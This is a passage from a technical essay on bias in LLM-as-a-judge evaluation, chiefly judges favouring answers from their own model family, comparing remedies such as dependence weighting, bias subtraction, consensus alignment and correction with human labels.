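Some practitioners think a judge's record matters much more than its relationship to the candidate. *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (hamel.dev, 2025), part of a guide for teams that build products on language models, advises that using the same model to produce and judge outputs "is usually fine". This advice concerns a judge that answers a narrow yes-or-no question, which is a different task from writing the output. The guide recommends checking the judge's verdicts against human labels on examples kept aside for testing, using the true positive rate (the share of good outputs the judge accepts) and the true negative rate (the share of bad outputs it rejects). It suggests considering another model if these rates are too low, but not by default, because adding a supplier can take considerable work.

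This is sensible advice for a team that wants to find faults in its own product. It is less convincing for a ranking of competing models, because the judge may penalize errors in its own answers less than errors in others. A test that pools all the candidates can hide this bias, as with *HealthBench*.

Suppose a judge evaluates its own answers and a rival's, 30% of each are bad, and it treats the good answers alike. If it rejects 90% of the rival's bad answers but only 80% of its own, its acceptance rate for its own answers will be 3 percentage points higher, even though its combined true negative rate of 85% looks acceptable.

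The standard can still work for a ranking if the operator measures both rates for each candidate. The operator would need about 260 bad answers per candidate to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 90%, which means labelling nearly 900 answers for each. An operator that has those labels and finds no difference has good grounds to keep a related judge. For most other operators, using an unrelated judge will be cheaper than collecting the labels.

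## Correcting and weighting judges instead of removing them

An operator may have no unrelated judge available, or may not want to lose its most accurate one. It can then keep the judge and try to limit the effect of any bias by giving the judge's vote less weight, correcting its scores or checking some of its verdicts against a more reliable source.

### Weighting by accuracy and dependence

Exclusion sets a judge's weight to zero. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai and colleagues tried something more gradual, using their measures of how often two models make the same mistakes. When the panel judges a given candidate, judge $m$ has the weight

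$$w_m = \frac{q_m^{\kappa}\, e^{-\eta_1 R_m - \eta_2 T_m}}{\sum_l q_l^{\kappa}\, e^{-\eta_1 R_l - \eta_2 T_l}}$$

Here $q_m$ is the judge's competence, estimated on questions with known answers. $R_m$ is its average dependence on the other judges, and $T_m$ is its dependence on the candidate. The constants $\kappa$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set how strongly each of these affects the judge's weight. With $\eta_2 = 1$, a judge whose dependence on the candidate is 0.7 has half the weight of an otherwise identical judge with no such dependence.

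The researchers used three judges, set the constants on 500 questions and tested the panel on 500 others. A majority vote had an accuracy of 0.847. Weighting by accuracy alone raised this to 0.881, and adding the dependence penalties raised it to 0.882. Accuracy weighting therefore produced almost all of the 3.5-point gain over majority voting. The abstract gives only that total, which makes the penalties look much more useful than they were. The penalties helped precision slightly more, raising it to 0.896 after accuracy weighting had raised it from 0.870 to 0.891.

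Three judges are too few for a good test of weighting. Suppose the panel approves an answer when more than half the weight is in favour. If no judge has more than half the weight, any two judges outvote the third, so the result is the same as a majority vote. If one judge has more than half, it decides alone. Since the accuracy weights changed the results, the panel was probably following its best judge. In a panel of nine, the penalties could shift weight away from a cluster of similar judges, as intended.

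This method can detect undeclared ties between models, but only if the models share wrong answers. A judge that favors a related model's prose style but makes different factual mistakes would keep its full weight.

### Asking for five small verdicts

Yang, Hu and colleagues changed what they ask the judge instead of how they weight it. Their judge picks the better of two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that wins on at least three wins overall. They reasoned that a familiar style can sway one overall choice more easily than five specific ones. This is stricter than the medical study, where the judges' final rankings did not have to follow the five criteria.

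The researchers reported results for the four models with the strongest self-preference. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but much of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The published figures imply an average reduction of only 10% to 19% for the other three, depending on how they calculated the overall average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

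With the new prompt, the judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before, but their verdicts may have become less consistent. That would lower the bias score even if the judges were just as biased, because the score counts only verdicts that stay the same when the order of the answers changes. Still, the method needs only a longer prompt, and an operator can use it without knowing which judges are biased.

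### Subtracting an estimated bias

Subtracting a judge's estimated bias toward its own model can have the same effect as excluding the judge. In the invented mortgage comparison, Larch 3 Large gave its own model a win rate 6 points higher than two unrelated judges did on the same answers. Subtracting those 6 points gives exactly the unrelated judges' win rate, so Larch's vote no longer affects the result. To keep any information from the vote, the operator would have to estimate the bias on different answers and assume that it carries over.

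An operator with only one judge has a harder problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that pairwise verdicts alone cannot separate bias from quality. Suppose the log-odds that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ are

$$(\theta_a - \theta_b) + c\,(x_a - x_b)$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 if the answer has some feature and 0 if not, and $c$ is the judge's bias towards that feature. Now add any number to the quality of every answer with the feature, and subtract the same number from $c$. Every predicted verdict stays the same. A judge that overrates long answers therefore behaves just like a fair judge whose long answers happen to be better. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of $c$ fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help.

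Statistical software can still estimate $c$, but only by assuming that quality is unrelated to the feature. Xu and colleagues studied wordiness. When they made sure the assumption held, the correction raised the share of the five best answers, out of 30, that five cheap judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. When better answers tended to be longer and the link was strong enough, the correction was harmful because it removed real quality.

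The same algebra applies to one judge's preference for its own model family if $x$ marks answers from that family. We must then assume that the family's answers are no better than other models' answers, but the purpose of the evaluation was to test whether they are.

A small set of trusted labels can show whether a correction helps. For wordiness, the operator can also show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, which keeps the quality fixed. Authorship is harder to vary this way. An unrelated model can reword both answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did in the AlpacaEval experiment, but the rewording may not remove everything the judge favours.

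### Aligning judges with their consensus

Some corrections need access to the judge's internal probabilities. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) that estimates bias from these probabilities and subtracts it. The method is hard to apply to closed models because it compares a model before and after its developer fine-tuned it.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that needs neither probabilities nor human labels. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged pairs of the answers. Each judge's verdicts produced its own set of Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. After each comparison, candidate $i$'s rating changes by

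$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(r - \hat{p})$$

where $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat{p}$ is the chance of winning that the current ratings predict, and $K$ sets the size of the change. The researchers trained a small neural network to choose $K$ for each comparison and to replace $r$ with a value between 0 and 1. The network receives a measure of how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can discount wins for similar text. Its training rewards it for bringing every judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

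On 100 new prompts, the spread between the judges' ratings fell by 63%, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. But the average of the ten judges' original ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, so an operator that has all ten judges would do better to average them. The method makes more sense for an operator that trains the network once and can run only one judge afterwards.

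The training target can also be wrong. Suppose two judges overrate a candidate by 6 and 4 points, and a third underrates it by 1. If all three move to their average, which is 3 points too high, the total absolute error falls from 11 to 9. Zhang and colleagues show that alignment reduces bias in this sense. But the third judge's error has grown from 1 point to 3, and the panel's average is still 3 points too high. If most of the judges are related to the candidate and favour it, alignment makes the remaining judge favour it too.

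Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a preference that most judges share. Their panel included three GLM models, so any preference common to those models counted three times in the consensus. The GLM models come from Zhipu AI, where several of the researchers worked and whose annotation team supplied the human ratings.

One of their tests shows that agreement between judges can be misleading. When they hid the judge's own answer from the network, the judges' ratings moved even closer together, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than with no correction.

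### Correcting scores with human labels

Human labels provide a target that does not depend on the judges. Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers from one candidate, and people label another 200 answers chosen at random. On those 200, the judge approves 82% and the people approve 73%. The judge is 9 points too generous, so the corrected score is 71%. In general, with $N$ answers that only the judge has marked and $n$ that people have marked too, the estimate is

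$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

where $s$ is the human mark and $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's. This is called prediction-powered inference. It corrects a bias whatever its cause, so the operator doesn't need to know whether the judge favours its relatives or is merely lenient.

The labels limit its precision, however many answers the judge marks. If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of the 200 answers, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 5 points. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many labels a judge can save. They compared the best possible correction with simply averaging the human marks, and found that the judge can stretch the labels by a factor of at most

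$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. They then proved that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the gold labels is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's true score. The factor is then at most 2, so a judge no better than the candidate can save at most half the labels.

Suppose a candidate gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge marks 90 of the 100 correctly, so there are 10 wrong answers and 10 judging mistakes. If the judge accepts 5 of the wrong answers and rejects 5 of the right ones, $\tau$ is about 1.25, so an operator that needed 1,000 labels still needs about 800. If it catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones, $\tau$ is 1.8, so the operator needs about 560.

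The proof has several conditions:

- People and judge both mark answers as right or wrong. The researchers proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for this method of correction.
- The labelled answers are a random sample.
- The corrected score must be free of bias. An operator willing to accept some bias can use fewer labels, or none.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If judging is easier, the judge may agree with the gold labels more often than the candidate is right, and the limit no longer applies. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the candidate could stretch the labels by a factor of up to 4.

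The last condition matters most in practice. In a close pairwise contest, the candidate's score is near 50%, so almost any useful judge exceeds it. Even then, the saving may be modest. On an evenly split two-way choice, a judge that agrees 85% of the time and errs equally often in each direction gives a factor of 1.96. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with right-or-wrong marks, Dorner and colleagues found factors above 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

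The operator needs separate labels for each candidate, which makes it tempting to measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to everyone. If the judge accepts a share $q_1$ of right answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of wrong ones, and approves a share $\hat{p}$ of a candidate's answers, the Rogan–Gladen formula from epidemiology gives

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

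This correction assumes that the judge treats every candidate alike, but a judge with self-preference favors its own answers. In the earlier example, a judge rejected 90% of an equally good rival's bad answers but only 80% of its own, and so scored itself 3 points higher. If it accepts 95% of good answers from either, correcting both scores with the average rates widens the false lead to 3.75 points, because the formula divides the gap by 0.8.

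Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, as the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Using separate labels to correct each model restored the right order but exaggerated Gemma's lead to about 15 points. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the raw and shared-rate results also erred against Gemma 3, even though the two models are from the same family. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them.

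*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows error rates to vary across groups of answers. An operator could treat each candidate as a group, but would still need labels from each.

### Checking verdicts against sources

An operator can also let a panel decide the easy cases and check the rest, usually those on which the judges disagree. This misses errors that all the judges share. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) checks the answers that the panel accepts, including those accepted unanimously.

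The researchers used a panel of three small open models to judge short factual claims without looking anything up. Some claims were true, and others contained an altered number or name. The researchers first measured, on a labelled sample, whether the judges accepted the same false claims more often than independent judges would. If the judges did, the panel rechecked every later claim that a majority had accepted, this time with a trusted reference text. Claims that the panel had initially rejected were not rechecked.

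Without references, the panel accepted 42.7% of claims with altered numbers and 11.9% of those with altered names. Checking claims against references reduced both figures to zero. Checking only the claims on which the judges disagreed would have reduced them to 20.1% and 3.5%.

The improvement came entirely from checking claims against references. Whenever the test for shared errors flagged a panel, the method checked every accepted claim, so the test only determined whether to start checking. On a set of self-contradictory claims, where the panel already made few mistakes, the test never triggered checking. This avoided the need for references on about 28% of the claims, but the false acceptance rate was 1.3% instead of 0.9%.

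The panel also rejected many true claims, which the method never reviewed. It accepted only 58% to 64% of true claims. When every claim was checked, all the true ones were accepted and still no altered numbers or names got through. Poor references made this problem worse. When a basic keyword search supplied the references for scientific claims, false acceptances fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but acceptance of true claims fell from 59.5% to about 30%.

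Zhou and Lin did not test whether judges favoured their own text. A reference leaves judges less room to do so, but may not eliminate the bias, since Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even with objective criteria.

### Using answers that a program can check

An operator may not need a judge when a program can check the answer. A program can confirm that the monthly payment on a $300,000 mortgage at 6% over 30 years is $1,798.65, and its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. It can't assess whether a fixed rate was good advice for the borrower, so the operator can have the program check the sums and a judge assess the advice. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers evaluators that work partly this way, building a verdict from explicit checks.

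If a model first has to extract the figure from a long reply, it can still make errors that favour one candidate. Dropping everything a program can't check would avoid this, but a test of mortgage advice could then end up measuring only arithmetic.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What the operator needs | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by dependence | Questions with known answers, for judges and candidates | Favour for a style or author that does not appear as shared mistakes |
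| Five separate choices | A longer prompt | Most of the self-preference in three of the four judges tested |
| Subtracting a bias | Gold labels, unrelated judges or, for some methods, the judge's likelihoods | Preferences shared with the judges that supplied the estimate |
| Aligning with a consensus | Several judges, mostly unrelated to any one candidate | Any preference that most of the judges share |
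| Correcting with human labels | Gold labels for each candidate | Errors in the human labels |
| Checking against sources | Labelled claims and trusted references | Errors that the references cannot settle, and true claims already rejected |
| Checkable answers | A task with definite answers | Qualities that a program cannot measure |

Human labels deal with the widest range of judge conflicts because they work even when nobody knows how the judge and candidate are related, but they are the most expensive remedy. An operator that can afford only a few hundred labels could use them on the top two or three candidates in the ranking, where a small bias is most likely to matter.

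None of these remedies removes the operator's own conflict of interest, and they can even make it easier to act on. An operator with a commercial tie to one candidate could try several corrections and publish the one that favors that candidate. In *K-Bench*, switching between reasonable ways of counting the votes was enough to change the winner. The operator should therefore choose its correction before seeing the ranking, and publish the uncorrected scores as well.
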